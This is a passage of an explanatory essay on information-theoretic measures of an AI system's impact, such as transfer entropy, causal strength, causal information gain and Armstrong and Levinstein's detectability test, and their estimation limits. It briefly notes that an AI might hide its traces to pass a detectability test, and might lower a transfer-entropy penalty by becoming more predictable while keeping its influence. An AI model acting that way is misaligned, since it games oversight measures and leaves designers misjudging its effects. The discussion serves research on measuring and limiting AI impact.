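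Finding $p(w\mid do(a))$ is difficult because it requires real experiments, a good simulator or knowledge of how the system works. Ay and Polani give an example in which the flow depends on what would happen in situations that never arise. Adapted to the lamp, an operator tosses a coin and tells both an AI and a human assistant the result. Both relay it faithfully, so they never disagree, and the lamp always follows their signals. If they did disagree, the lamp would follow the AI in one version of the wiring and light at random in another. Both versions produce identical records, but with the assistant's signal held fixed, the flow from the AI to the lamp is 1 bit in the first and 0.31 bits in the second.

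Intervention by itself does not solve the staircase problem either. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) consider an experimenter who randomizes one input of an exclusive-or while the other is an independent fair coin. They find zero information between the first input and the output, because the output is a fair coin whichever value the experimenter chooses. To find the 1 bit, the experimenter has to keep track of the other input's value too, or randomize both inputs and consider them together.

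### Cutting the wire

Information flow can also miss an AI that holds something steady. Suppose a child flips the bottom switch of the staircase lamp at random, and the AI watches and always sets the top switch so that the lamp stays off. Without the AI, the lamp would be on half the time, so the AI has an effect.

If an experimenter sets the top switch at random, the lamp is on half the time for either setting, because the child is still playing with the other switch. So the information flow is zero. Under Ay and Polani's full formula, the experimenter can also fix the child's switch, but then the AI has only one response, and there are no differing actions to compare. Janzing and colleagues use the same logical structure to argue that information flow is unsatisfactory.

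Their alternative is to cut the connection between cause and effect instead of setting the cause. The AI goes on choosing as before, but its choices no longer reach the lamp. The loose end of the wire receives random settings, in the same proportions as the AI's own. The strength of the connection is the divergence between what normally happens and what happens with the wire cut:

$$C_{A\to W} = \sum_{a,z,w}P(a,z,w)\,\log_2\frac{P(w\mid a,z)}{\sum_{a'}P(a')\,P(w\mid a',z)}$$

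Here $z$ stands for the other direct causes of $w$, such as the child's switch. With the wire cut, the lamp is on half the time instead of never, and the strength is 1 bit.

Janzing and colleagues wanted a measure that satisfies five postulates:

- If a connection has zero strength, a causal diagram without it can still account for the data.
- If the AI's action is the only cause of the outcome, and nothing else links them, the strength equals their mutual information.
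- The strength depends only on how the outcome responds to its direct causes and on how often those causes take each combination of values.
- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information between action and outcome, given the other direct causes.
- If a group of connections has zero strength together, each smaller group within it also has zero strength.

They do not insist that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five. Theirs does, and they also show how it repairs the problem with deterministic policies:

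$$C_{A\to W} = I(A;W\mid Z) + D\big(P(W\mid Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}(W\mid Z)\big)$$

The first term is zero when $Z$ determines the AI's action, as it does for the AI that watches the child. The score then equals the second term, which compares the outcomes an observer sees in each situation with those that would occur if the AI's actions were random.

The measured strength depends on how many connections the analyst cuts at once. Suppose an AI sends the same command over five lines, and the receiver follows the majority. Cutting any two lines changes nothing, so each line has zero strength, but all five together have a strength of 1 bit if the AI issues its two commands equally often. Strength can also be very large when one action has many direct effects. A button that is on half the time and controls a million homes, with a separate wire to each, has a strength of a million bits. If the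 button instead controls the homes through a single main breaker, cutting the wire from the button to the breaker gives a strength of 1 bit.

### Uncertainty after an intervention

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, start from a different question, which is how far setting one variable narrows down another. They define causal entropy as the average uncertainty that remains about an outcome after someone sets its cause:

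$$H_c(W\mid do(A\sim A')) = \sum_a p_{A'}(a)\,H(W\mid do(a))$$

The "intervention protocol" $A'$ specifies how often the experimenter uses each setting, which need not match how often the AI does. Causal information gain is the resulting fall in uncertainty:

$$I_c(W\mid do(A\sim A')) = H(W) - H_c(W\mid do(A\sim A'))$$

In their ice-cream shop example, observing how many people are wearing shorts gives 0.56 bits of information about sales, and observing whether the shop is advertising gives 0.41 bits. Warm weather increases both shorts-wearing and sales, but making people wear shorts doesn't affect sales, so its causal information gain is zero. The causal information gain of advertising is still 0.41 bits.

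A positive gain proves a real effect, but a gain of zero does not rule one out. Entropy depends only on the set of probabilities, not on which outcome has which probability. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of failing this year if an AI leaves the gates open, as it always does, and 90% if someone closes them. The uncertainty about whether the dam will fail is 0.47 bits in either case, so the causal information gain is zero, although closing the gates makes failure nine times as likely. Simoes and colleagues prove the general point with a more elaborate three-variable model.

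*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) shows that the gain can also be negative. The AI that counters the child's switch is an example. The lamp's state is certain while the AI is in charge but has 1 bit of uncertainty once an experimenter takes over the AI's switch, so the gain is −1 bit. A designer who subtracted this gain from the AI's reward would be rewarding the AI for its influence. The paper also shows that, while ordinary mutual information cannot increase along a chain of causes, causal information gain does not obey the corresponding rule.

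### An AI that never varies

An AI that always keeps the lamp on scores zero on every measure so far. Information flow compares the effects of different actions, weighting each by how often the AI takes it, and this AI takes only one. Cutting the wire makes no difference because the loose end still receives "on" every time. Causal information gain is zero because setting the switch makes the lamp no more predictable than it already was.

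One remedy is to give every possible action some weight, even those the AI never takes. Janzing and colleagues considered using channel capacity, the quantity empowerment is based on, but decided against it, partly because the effects of actions that rarely or never occur are hard to estimate from data. Capacity also gives the same score to an AI that keeps the lamp on and an AI that never touches the switch, since both could do the same things.

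Comparing the outcome with what happens if the AI does nothing separates these two AIs. Take the badly wired lamp, which disobeys its switch one time in ten, and assume that the switch stays at "off" unless the AI moves it. The lamp is then on 10% of the time without the AI and 90% of the time with it. The divergence between the two is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 2.54 \text{ bits per tick}$$

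and for an AI that leaves the switch alone, it is zero. This is the kind of comparison that Lindner and colleagues proposed. It requires the designer to specify what "doing nothing" means, which none of the other formulas did.

It can also produce an infinite penalty. If the wiring were perfect, the lamp would never be on without the AI, so the forecast would rule out what actually happens and the divergence from it would be infinite. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes the most general form of this problem, comparing the world in which an AI is switched on with the world in which it never comes on. The first world contains a running AI, which is impossible in the second, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is infinite before the AI has done anything.

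### Does the world reveal that the AI was on?

For their comparison, Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately make the AI's start signal unreliable by sending it along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write $X$ for the signal getting through and $\neg X$ for its being blocked. Because chance decides between the two, as in a randomized trial, any systematic difference between the resulting worlds comes from the AI.

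One of their proposals avoids the infinity by describing the world through a huge number of varied measurements, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination of readings:

$$R = \max_V\big|P(V\mid X) - P(V\mid \neg X)\big|$$

The designer does not have to specify which readings matter, but does have to exclude those that directly reveal the AI's presence, such as its electricity use. The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of the remaining readings.

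Another proposal asks whether anyone could tell, long afterwards, that the AI had been on. Armstrong and Levinstein compare it to asking whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London. If no trace of that person remains and the evidence does not favour either answer, he or she probably had very little impact. For an AI, they imagine an ideal reasoner who examines the world some time later, for example after fifty years. A reasoner with access to every detail might always find some sign of the AI, so they ask how much of the data it would need. The reasoner receives a random fraction $\rho$ of the data, written $g^\rho$, along with background knowledge $b$. The measure is the smallest fraction at which

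$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P(g^\rho\mid X,b)}{P(g^\rho\mid\neg X,b)}\right] > 10$$

or at which the same holds with the ratio turned upside down. A small fraction means a large impact, so a penalty would have to rise as the fraction falls. The threshold of 10 is, as they acknowledge, somewhat arbitrary.

For the AI that always keeps the badly wired lamp on, one reading of the lamp gives an expected ratio of 8.1 and two give 66, so two readings are enough. If the AI leaves the switch alone, the ratio stays at 1 however many readings the reasoner collects. The AI is easy to detect here because it is consistent, which is also why it scored zero on the other measures.

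The test has practical problems. People may react just because an AI is running, so Armstrong and Levinstein would seal it off to hide whether it is on. Useful work also leaves traces, so they suggest exempting the AI's intended output by comparing only worlds in which the same message comes out. But then the test can't be used to judge whether the message is safe. An AI might also learn to hide its traces instead of avoiding them.

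The test result can also be expressed in bits. If a fair coin decides whether the AI comes on, the mutual information between the coin and the later state of the world is between 0 and 1 bit. LuValle and colleagues use a score of this form for much smaller interventions, in which a coin decides whether to flip one cell of a simulated system. The table shows the main measures for five AIs, assuming perfect wiring and considering only one tick of the lamp. An AI that is off leaves its switch at "off", and for causal information gain, a fair coin sets the switch.

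| What the AI does | Transfer entropy | Information flow | Cutting the wire | Causal information gain | On-or-off coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the only switch by tossing a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Sets the only switch to what the lamp last showed (the lamp starts at random) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Tosses a coin for one staircase switch while a person does so for the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
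| Counters a child's random flips so that the lamp stays off | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Always keeps the only switch on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No column is positive in every row. The on-or-off coin gives zero only for the AI that shares the staircase with a person tossing coins, and it is debatable whether that is a mistake. The lamp is on half the time with or without the AI. But if the same evening were replayed without the AI and with the person's coin tosses unchanged, the lamp would often differ, so in that sense the AI does affect it. Penalizing such differences, however, would mean penalizing the AI for every accident that follows from its existence. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins. Armstrong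 and Levinstein do not want this to count as high impact, because any number of trivial events could have swung the result and nobody could have predicted which way.

### What transfer entropy is good for

None of this shows that transfer entropy is a bad measure of what it was designed for. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that people have conflated two quantities. Transfer entropy measures how much better an observer can predict the target after learning what the source is doing. Information flow measures how much the target changes when somebody changes the source. Both are legitimate things to measure, and they can differ greatly.

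They compared the two on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that update together according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They used rule 54, which produces a repeating background with patterns called gliders that move across it. The average transfer entropy from each cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when they also conditioned on the neighbour's other input. The information flow was 0.523 bits.

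Most of the difference came from the background. A background cell's future is almost perfectly predictable from its own past, so its neighbours add almost nothing to a forecast. But changing a neighbour would change the cell, and this causal effect was about as strong in the background as in the gliders. Transfer entropy was high only at the gliders, which makes it useful for finding where something new is happening. An impact measure should also count the effects in the background, where cells keep each other in a repeating pattern.

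Lizier and Prokopenko made transfer entropy approximate causal effect by conditioning on the neighbour's other input and only the latest state of the target, instead of its last sixteen states. The result was 0.521 bits, almost equal to the information flow. The general advice is to condition only on the direct causes of the target's next state. This will often fail for an AI, because the present state of the world is usually both a direct cause of the next state and what the AI is responding to. Conditioning on it fixes the action of a deterministic AI, so the score is zero again. The approximation also fails if important combinations of events never occur. For example, a short circuit may start fires only where there is flammable material, and the danger won't show up in data where the two never coincide.

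*Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model* (Pang and Wang, 2025) tested how well transfer entropy tracks influence in a simulated flock. Each bird adjusts its heading in response to its neighbours, with some random error. Because Pang and Wang wrote the rules, they could calculate influence directly, as the average angle by which a leader turns a follower. They simulated one leader and one follower, varying how strongly the follower responded and the size of the random error.

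Transfer entropy rose almost linearly with influence when the noise was held constant, but not when the strength of the response was held constant and the noise varied. When the follower tended to align with the leader, more noise always increased the influence, but transfer entropy first rose and then fell. When the follower tended to turn away, there was a response strength at which the influence was 45 degrees at every noise level, while transfer entropy fell as the noise increased. Noise in the leader's movements generally raised transfer entropy because it gave the follower something unpredictable to respond to, while noise in the follower's movements generally lowered it. Pang and Wang also tried three methods of isolating the "unique" information that James and colleagues wanted, and none worked ideally.

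Their results suggest that transfer entropy could rank AIs by influence if the AIs were equally unpredictable and worked in equally noisy surroundings. Penalizing transfer entropy makes it hard to keep the AIs equally unpredictable, since an AI can lower its score by becoming more predictable without losing any influence.

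## What happens when the AI and the world respond to the same events?

An AI can have a high transfer entropy without affecting anyone, because the same events may affect both the AI and the world. The shared cause might be a news story, an election or just the passage of time during training. A designer can remove the false score by recording the shared cause and conditioning on it, but may then also miss an AI that does influence people. Randomizing some of the AI's actions separates the two cases, but only for actions that are safe to take at random.

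### One record, two worlds

Suppose each morning the news about a company is good or bad with equal probability. An AI reads the news and posts "good" or "bad" at nine o'clock. By noon, people have bought the company's shares if the news was good and sold them if it was bad. In the reading world, people read the news themselves and ignore the AI. In the copying world, they never see the news and do whatever the AI's post suggests.

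The posts and trades are identical in both worlds. Past trades don't help predict today's trades, because each day's news is a new coin toss, but the AI's post predicts today's trades perfectly. The transfer entropy from the AI to the market is therefore 1 bit per day in both worlds, and the directed information over ten days is 10 bits. An impact penalty based on either measure would penalize the AI in the reading world for trades it didn't cause.

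If the designer also records the news and conditions on it, the transfer entropy falls to zero in both worlds, because anyone who knows the news can already predict the trades. Zero is correct in the reading world but wrong in the copying world, where every trade depends on the AI's post.

Conditioning is also only as accurate as the designer's record of the news. If the designer's news feed garbles one item in ten, someone who sees only the feed still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the trades. The AI's post removes all of that uncertainty, so the AI scores 0.47 bits per day in both worlds.

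The two worlds behave differently only when someone sets the AI's post independently of the news. People in the reading world still trade on the news, so the information flow is zero, while those in the copying world follow the altered post, so the flow is 1 bit.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) proposes a way to assign the bit when a mechanism has two inputs that always agree but uses only one of them. The analyst ignores any difference in an input that would not change the mechanism's response, so the whole bit goes to the input that the mechanism uses. But the analyst has to know what would happen if the inputs disagreed, as with the AI and the assistant who both relayed a coin toss.

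### Accounts that post the same stories

Researchers have run into this problem with real data. In *Information Transfer in Social Media*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011) calculated transfer entropy between Twitter accounts using only the times at which each account posted links. Their data covered 3.5 million tweets from about 800,000 users over three weeks in 2010. Transfer entropy from an account to a follower correlated somewhat (0.22) with actual sharing, measured as the number of links the account posted first and the follower posted later.

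The pairs with the highest transfer entropy were all promotional accounts. The top two posted identical messages within seconds of each other, which suggests that one operator may have run both. The measure was also high in both directions between Marina Silva, a candidate for president of Brazil, and a Brazilian news service, although neither account ever reposted or mentioned the other. Ver Steeg and Galstyan attribute this to both accounts responding to the upcoming debates and election. They suggest that high transfer entropy in both directions could help identify outside causes. That clue would be missing in the reading world, where the trades don't help predict what the AI will post tomorrow.

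High transfer entropy in only one direction does not prove influence either. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics*, compared what accounts posted as well as when. One pair of accounts had no visible connection, but in 228 of 288 exchanges they posted the same news story. Converted to bits, the transfer entropy was about 0.35 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, and the same account always posted first. The order would be expected to vary if both accounts were reading the same website, but one might have used a service that posts stories the instant they appear. That account would then always post first without influencing the other. An AI that reads a news feed in milliseconds would also post before people do, so transfer entropy would be higher from the AI to them than the reverse, even if nobody read its posts.

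### Influence or similarity?

A shared driver can be a lasting similarity as well as an event. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, they may have become friends because both like taking risks, or both may have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Restraining Joey would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey influences him, but nobody can test this by repeatedly making Joey jump.

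Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone cannot generally separate influence from similarity that the researcher hasn't measured. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. What Joey did yesterday gives some information about his character and, because people tend to befriend people like themselves, about Ian's character too. Ian's character affects what he does today, so Joey's past helps predict Ian's behaviour even if neither affects the other. Conditioning on Ian's own past doesn't solve this, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear.

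People also choose which AI systems they use. If cautious investors prefer a cautious AI adviser, its advice will help predict which investors sell, whether or not they follow it.

One proposed test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should make Joey's behaviour a better predictor of Ian's than the reverse. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this test in a 2007 study of whether obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. In about 77% of the networks, the estimates still differed in the direction that Christakis and Fowler took as a sign of influence, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

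Measuring more characteristics helps, but it is hard to know when enough have been measured. Shalizi and Thomas discuss work by Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan, who matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics before estimating how much friends influenced one another. Any characteristic missing from the 46 could still have affected both who became friends and what they did. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes this problem from that of friends who share surroundings, and describes the available data on social networks as very unlikely to cover enough characteristics.

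### Learners that never met

Nobody knows how much influence there was in these social media data. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) tested transfer entropy on agents that could not have influenced each other.

Papadopoulos and Psannis trained agents by reinforcement learning in two games. One is a social dilemma, in which each player decides whether to cooperate and sees only how many players cooperated in the previous round. The other is a race along a corridor, in which the payoff depends on how many players arrive together. For each of 100 random seeds, they trained agents in six separate runs of 12,000 rounds each and formed 20 pairs of agents from different runs, giving 2,000 pairs per game. The agents in a pair had never played together, so the true influence between them was zero.

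For each pair, they calculated the transfer entropy and then recalculated it 200 times with one agent's actions shuffled. They counted the pair as positive if the real value exceeded nearly all the shuffled values, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time. When they included the whole training period, 100% of pairs were positive in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the race.

The shared driver was the agents' progress through training. They began by choosing actions at random, to explore, and explored less and less until about round 7,800. In the social dilemma, their cooperation fell from about half of rounds to about one in a hundred. An agent that has just cooperated is therefore probably at an early stage, when agents in other runs were also cooperating often, so each agent's actions help predict the other's. Shuffling one agent's actions across the whole run destroys this pattern,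 which makes the real data look unusually predictable by comparison. Papadopoulos and Psannis stress that the test makes no statistical mistake. The two records are related, but not because one agent influenced the other.

The typical false positive in the social dilemma was only 0.012 bits per round, but over 12,000 rounds that adds up to more than 140 bits. A penalty on the total would therefore penalize an agent for supposedly influencing another agent it never met. Ignoring small values doesn't help much, because a cutoff high enough to remove all the false positives would also have removed 21.7% of the genuine links in a separate group of agents that did play together.

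Two obvious fixes left the rate at 100%. One gave each agent its own exploration schedule. The other conditioned on the actions of one or two agents from other runs, which is roughly what causation entropy would do. Keeping exploration constant reduced the rate to 23.5%, still far too high, probably because learning also makes behaviour drift. Papadopoulos and Psannis also reproduced the problem without any agents or games, using simulated coin tosses whose probabilities changed over time.

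Three remedies did much better:

- Discarding the first 8,000 rounds, when exploration was still falling.
- Conditioning on the stage of training, by dividing each run into 32 blocks and treating the block number as known.
- Shuffling actions only within each block, so that the shuffled data drift in the same way as the real data.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that still tested positive. A working remedy should give about 5% or less.

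| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners per run | Race, four learners per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Conditioning on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |
| Shuffling within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks was the only remedy that worked in both original games, the social dilemma with one learner per run and the race with four. But all three remedies failed when Papadopoulos and Psannis put four learners into the social dilemma. The learners' behaviour was still drifting after exploration had levelled off, and only 43.7% of their records passed a test for steady behaviour, compared with 95.7% with one learner. Papadopoulos and Psannis have not identified why the drift continued.

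An impact measure also has to detect real influence. To test this, the social dilemma records were altered so that one agent copied the other's previous action 4% of the time. Shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of these links, compared with 58% for conditioning and 48.5% for discarding early rounds. The original test was positive for every pair, with or without a link, so its results could not show which pairs were linked.

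Slow influence is harder to detect. Papadopoulos and Psannis also ran games that included an agent whose cooperation declined gradually, whatever the other players did. The agent did affect the learners, but shuffling within blocks detected this in only 43% of pairs, while discarding early rounds detected it in 57.5%. Shuffling within blocks leaves slow changes in place, so it treats slow influence as part of the background drift. For the same reason, it could miss an AI that shifts public opinion over several months.

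Shuffling within blocks also changes only the baseline that the transfer entropy is compared against. The transfer entropy is still 0.012 bits per round, so a designer using this remedy in a penalty would have to subtract the average transfer entropy across the shuffles.

### Bounds when the driver is hidden

If nobody has recorded the driver, it may still be possible to prove that the AI has at least a certain amount of influence. The wire-cutting measure of Janzing and colleagues cannot do this by itself, because they assume that no hidden variable affects more than one recorded variable. In *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities*, Chaves, Luft and colleagues (2014) allow for hidden causes and derive minimum values for the strength of a connection.

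With a record of only the AI and the market, the minimum is zero, because a hidden common cause could account for any correlation between them. A third variable can raise it. Let $A$ be the AI's post, $W$ the trades and $V$ the message on an electronic billboard in another city. If each hidden cause affects at most two of the three, and the only possible direct influence is from the AI to the trades, then

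$$C_{A\to W} \ge I(A;W) + I(A;V) - H(A)$$

where $C_{A\to W}$ is the strength of the AI's effect on the trades. Suppose the post, the trades and the billboard all agree every day. The minimum is then $1+1-1=1$ bit. For the post to match the billboard every day, whatever hidden cause they share must completely determine the post. That leaves no room for a different hidden cause to coordinate the post with the trades, so the AI must be influencing the trades.

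But the argument fails if the billboard also displays the news. The news then affects all three variables (the AI, the market and the billboard), and the formula would give 1 bit in the reading world, where the true influence is zero. A designer can use this bound only if they already know that no event affects all three.

### Randomizing some of the AI's actions

Randomization doesn't require that knowledge. Suppose the designer picks 2% of days at random and replaces the AI's post on those days with the result of a coin toss. The coin is independent of the news, the election and any driver the designer hasn't thought of. On those days, the post and the trades share 1 bit in the copying world and none in the reading world. The first day the coin contradicts the news is enough to tell the two worlds apart, though a noisier market would require many more such days.

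The drawback is that the AI now posts the wrong news on about 1% of days. The designer also has to analyse the randomized days separately. Over all days, the transfer entropy conditioned on the news would be only 0.08 bits in the copying world, because the AI still repeats the news 99% of the time. A result reliably above zero on the randomized days would be evidence of influence, whatever else was happening in the world, but a result of zero would not prove that the AI has no effect, as the example of the staircase lamp with two random switches showed.

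Sometimes the designer can influence the AI's action but not fully control it. Chaves and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which researchers assign treatments at random but patients don't always take them. If the assignment $Z$ affects the outcome $W$ only through the treatment, the strength of the treatment's effect is at least $I(Z;W)$, even if hidden factors affect both who takes the drug and who recovers. Suppose a coin toss suggests each day's post, but a human editor publishes the real news instead on 20% of days, chosen independently of the coin. The published post then matches the coin on 90% of days. In the copying world, the coin and the trades share 0.53 bits, a valid lower bound on the true strength of 1 bit. In the reading world, they share no information.

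Some AI systems, such as the learning agents that Papadopoulos and Psannis trained, already explore by choosing actions at random. If the software logs which actions were exploratory, an analyst could use only those. The agent chooses each exploratory action with equal probability from the same options throughout training, so the gradual decline in exploration would not create a false link.

A designer can use randomness to test whether the world is responding to an AI or both are responding to the same events. An astronomer who sees two stars brighten together can't run a similar test, because she can't dim one to find out whether the other responds. But an AI's decisions pass through software before they reach the world, and the designer can insert a random number generator there. The most extreme version is Armstrong and Levinstein's unreliable start signal, which leaves it to chance whether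 the AI turns on at all.

Randomizing one AI's posts does not show what would happen if many AIs changed theirs together. If people follow whatever most of a thousand copies post, the designer would have to randomize the copies as a group, just as the five lines to a receiver that follows the majority had to be cut together.

### Actions that nobody can randomize

Randomization can reveal the effects only of actions that the designer is willing to try. An AI that controls a dam could open the gates fully while the river is already high, and the designer may want to know how likely this is to flood the town downstream. To find out by experiment, the designer would have to let a random number generator open the gates. Experimenting less often lowers the danger on any given day but slows the learning. If a reliable estimate takes 20 openings, spreading them over a century instead of a month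 doesn't reduce the number the town faces.

The designer could instead try small random openings, or use a computer model of the river. Opening the gates by a centimetre would show how much the water rises downstream, but not the height at which the town's flood wall fails. A model can predict that height only if someone has already included the wall's strength in it.

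## How much data does an estimate need when the world has many variables?

So far, we have calculated every number of bits from known probabilities. A designer usually has only a finite log of what the AI did and what happened next, and must estimate the flow from that. Each variable added to the log can multiply the amount of data needed. Some estimators work with much less data if the world has a simple structure, but the designer often cannot tell from the log whether it does. An impact penalty also requires evidence that the flow is low, which is harder to get than evidence that there is some flow.

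### Ten million cells

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, counts how often each combination of events occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Suppose the world's state and the AI's action can each take ten values, and the designer looks at the last three steps of each. The world and the AI then have 1,000 possible histories each, and the world has ten possible next states, so the table of counts has 10 million cells.

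Suppose the AI and the world produce independent random digits, and the log covers 10,000 steps. Almost every combination of the two histories occurs only once, so the log shows only one next state for it, and the histories together seem to predict the world perfectly. Each history of the world alone occurs about ten times, with various next states, so it predicts much less. The plug-in estimate of the transfer entropy is therefore about 2.6 bits per step, although the true value is zero.

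Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, measured this false flow in simulations. With two-valued series, three steps of history and almost no remaining connection between the series, the estimate was about 35% of its largest possible value in a log of 100 steps, and still about 5% with 1,000 steps. With 25 values instead of two, even 10,000 steps and a single step of history gave 20 to 25%. For unrelated random series, the average false flow is approximately

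$$\frac{C^l(C^k-1)(C-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

where $C$ is the number of values, $k$ and $l$ are the steps of history for the source and the target, and $N$ is the number of steps in the log. A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits. With ten values and three steps on each side, the false flow is about 4.5 million divided by $N$. Getting it down to 0.01 nats would take 450 million steps, or 14 years at one step per second.

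Kirkley's correction starts from an imaginary message. Alice wants to send Bob the sequence of the world's next states, and Bob already knows the histories. The ordinary formula counts the bits she needs if Bob also has the table of counts. But he doesn't have it, so she must send that too, and the full cost per step is

$$H_C = \frac{1}{N}\log_2\Omega + H_M$$

Here $\Omega$ is the number of tables that fit what Bob knows, and $H_M$ is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual sequence from all those that fit the table. Kirkley's "reduced" transfer entropy is the fall in $H_C$ when Bob also knows the AI's history. That history makes the table larger, so the table takes more bits to send. If the history saves fewer bits than it adds, the result is negative, and the analyst concludes that the log contains no evidence of flow.

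The correction can greatly change how many links are found. Kirkley looked for links between hourly air-quality ratings at 18 stations in Hong Kong during April 2025. Ordinary transfer entropy gave 93 links with the usual 5% significance threshold and 32 with a stricter threshold adjusted for the many comparisons, while the reduced measure gave 20. In an impact penalty, though, the reduced measure can be negative even when the AI has a weak influence, if the log is too short to justify the larger table.

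### Distances instead of cells

Temperatures and prices don't come in ten values, and sorting them into cells loses detail. Nearest-neighbour estimators work from distances instead. Each moment in the log is a point whose coordinates are the values of all the variables. Where points are crowded together, the probability density is high and each point is unsurprising. The estimator finds the distance $\rho_i$ from each point to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour and computes

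$$H \approx \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\rho_i + \text{constant}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Transfer entropy combines four such entropies:

$$T_{A\to W} = H(W_{t+1},W_t^{(k)}) - H(W_t^{(k)}) - H(W_{t+1},W_t^{(k)},A_t^{(l)}) + H(W_t^{(k)},A_t^{(l)})$$

The method assumes that the density hardly changes between a point and its neighbours, which stops being true as the number of coordinates grows. Suppose 100,000 points are spread evenly through a cube. With two coordinates, a box holding ten of them covers 1% of each coordinate's range. With seven coordinates it covers 27%, and with 70 it covers 88%, so a point's nearest neighbours are no longer close to it.

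Tabachová, Jizba and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy*, found that estimates of this kind remained reasonable for fewer than six coordinates. A single world variable and a single action variable already exceed that with three steps of history each, because the largest of the four entropies has seven coordinates. Some of the error can be removed by shuffling the AI's actions, estimating the flow again and subtracting the result. In simple simulated systems with 100,000 steps, the corrected values closely matched the theory. (Shuffling is misleading when behaviour drifts during training, as it did in Papadopoulos and Psannis's games.)

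### Telling real pairs from mismatched ones

Neural estimators replace distances with a trained network. One common type relies on an inequality due to the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \ge \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big]$$

If $P$ is the distribution of real pairs (an action and the outcome that followed it) and $Q$ is the distribution of mismatched pairs (an action and an outcome from some other time), the divergence between them is the mutual information. The network computes a score $f$ for each pair and is trained to make the right-hand side as large as possible. In the ideal case, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's probability under $P$ and its probability under $Q$. To get transfer entropy, the analyst estimates how much the world's past and the AI's actions together reveal about the next state, then subtracts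 how much the past alone reveals.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, locate the problem in the last term. It averages an exponential, so a few very rare mismatched pairs with high scores can dominate it, and the sample may contain none of them. A sample of $N$ pairs misses an event of probability $1/N$ at least a quarter of the time. Suppose every real pair in the sample gets the top score $F$ and every mismatched pair gets 0. The estimate is then $F$, but a trustworthy bound has to allow for an unseen mismatched pair that also scores $F$. That leaves at most

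$$F - \ln\frac{e^{F}}{N} = \ln N$$

They go on to prove a limit for every possible estimator. Consider any method that takes $N$ independent samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information, and suppose the bound is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the true distribution. If $N$ is at least 50, then at least 96% of the time the bound is no higher than

$$2\ln N + 5\ \text{nats}$$

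The $2\ln N$ comes from the birthday problem. A sample of $N$ outcomes with no repeats may have come from an enormous set or from one only tens of times larger than $N^2$, because $N$ draws from a set of that size rarely include a repeat. A method that has to be right in both cases can't report more uncertainty than the smaller set allows. The same limit applies to mutual information, which can't exceed the uncertainty in the outcomes.

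To certify a flow of 100 nats (144 bits), a designer needs $2\ln N + 5 \ge 100$, so

$$N \ge e^{47.5} \approx 4\times10^{20}$$

At a billion samples per second, collecting this many would take more than 13,000 years. Flows this large are realistic. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) point out that the information shared by successive video frames grows with the number of objects in the scene. They also found that networks trained on such bounds often captured only a few of the objects. A penalty based on such a bound could miss an AI's effect on the other objects.

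### Estimators without a guarantee

The theorem does not apply to methods that assume something about the distribution, such as that it is Gaussian or has few possible outcomes. It also does not apply to methods that give an estimate without guaranteeing that the true value is at least as large.

McAllester and Stratos propose one of these. They train one model to predict an outcome without the paired variable and another to predict it from that variable, then subtract the second model's average error from the first's. A model's average error (in nats) is never below the true entropy, and a modest sample is enough to measure it accurately. But because both errors can be too high, the difference between them can be too high or too low. In a test with 128 pairs of Gaussian variables and a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2, while six estimators based on lower bounds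 gave between 4.9 and 62. McAllester and Stratos had tuned every method using the right answer, which a designer would not have.

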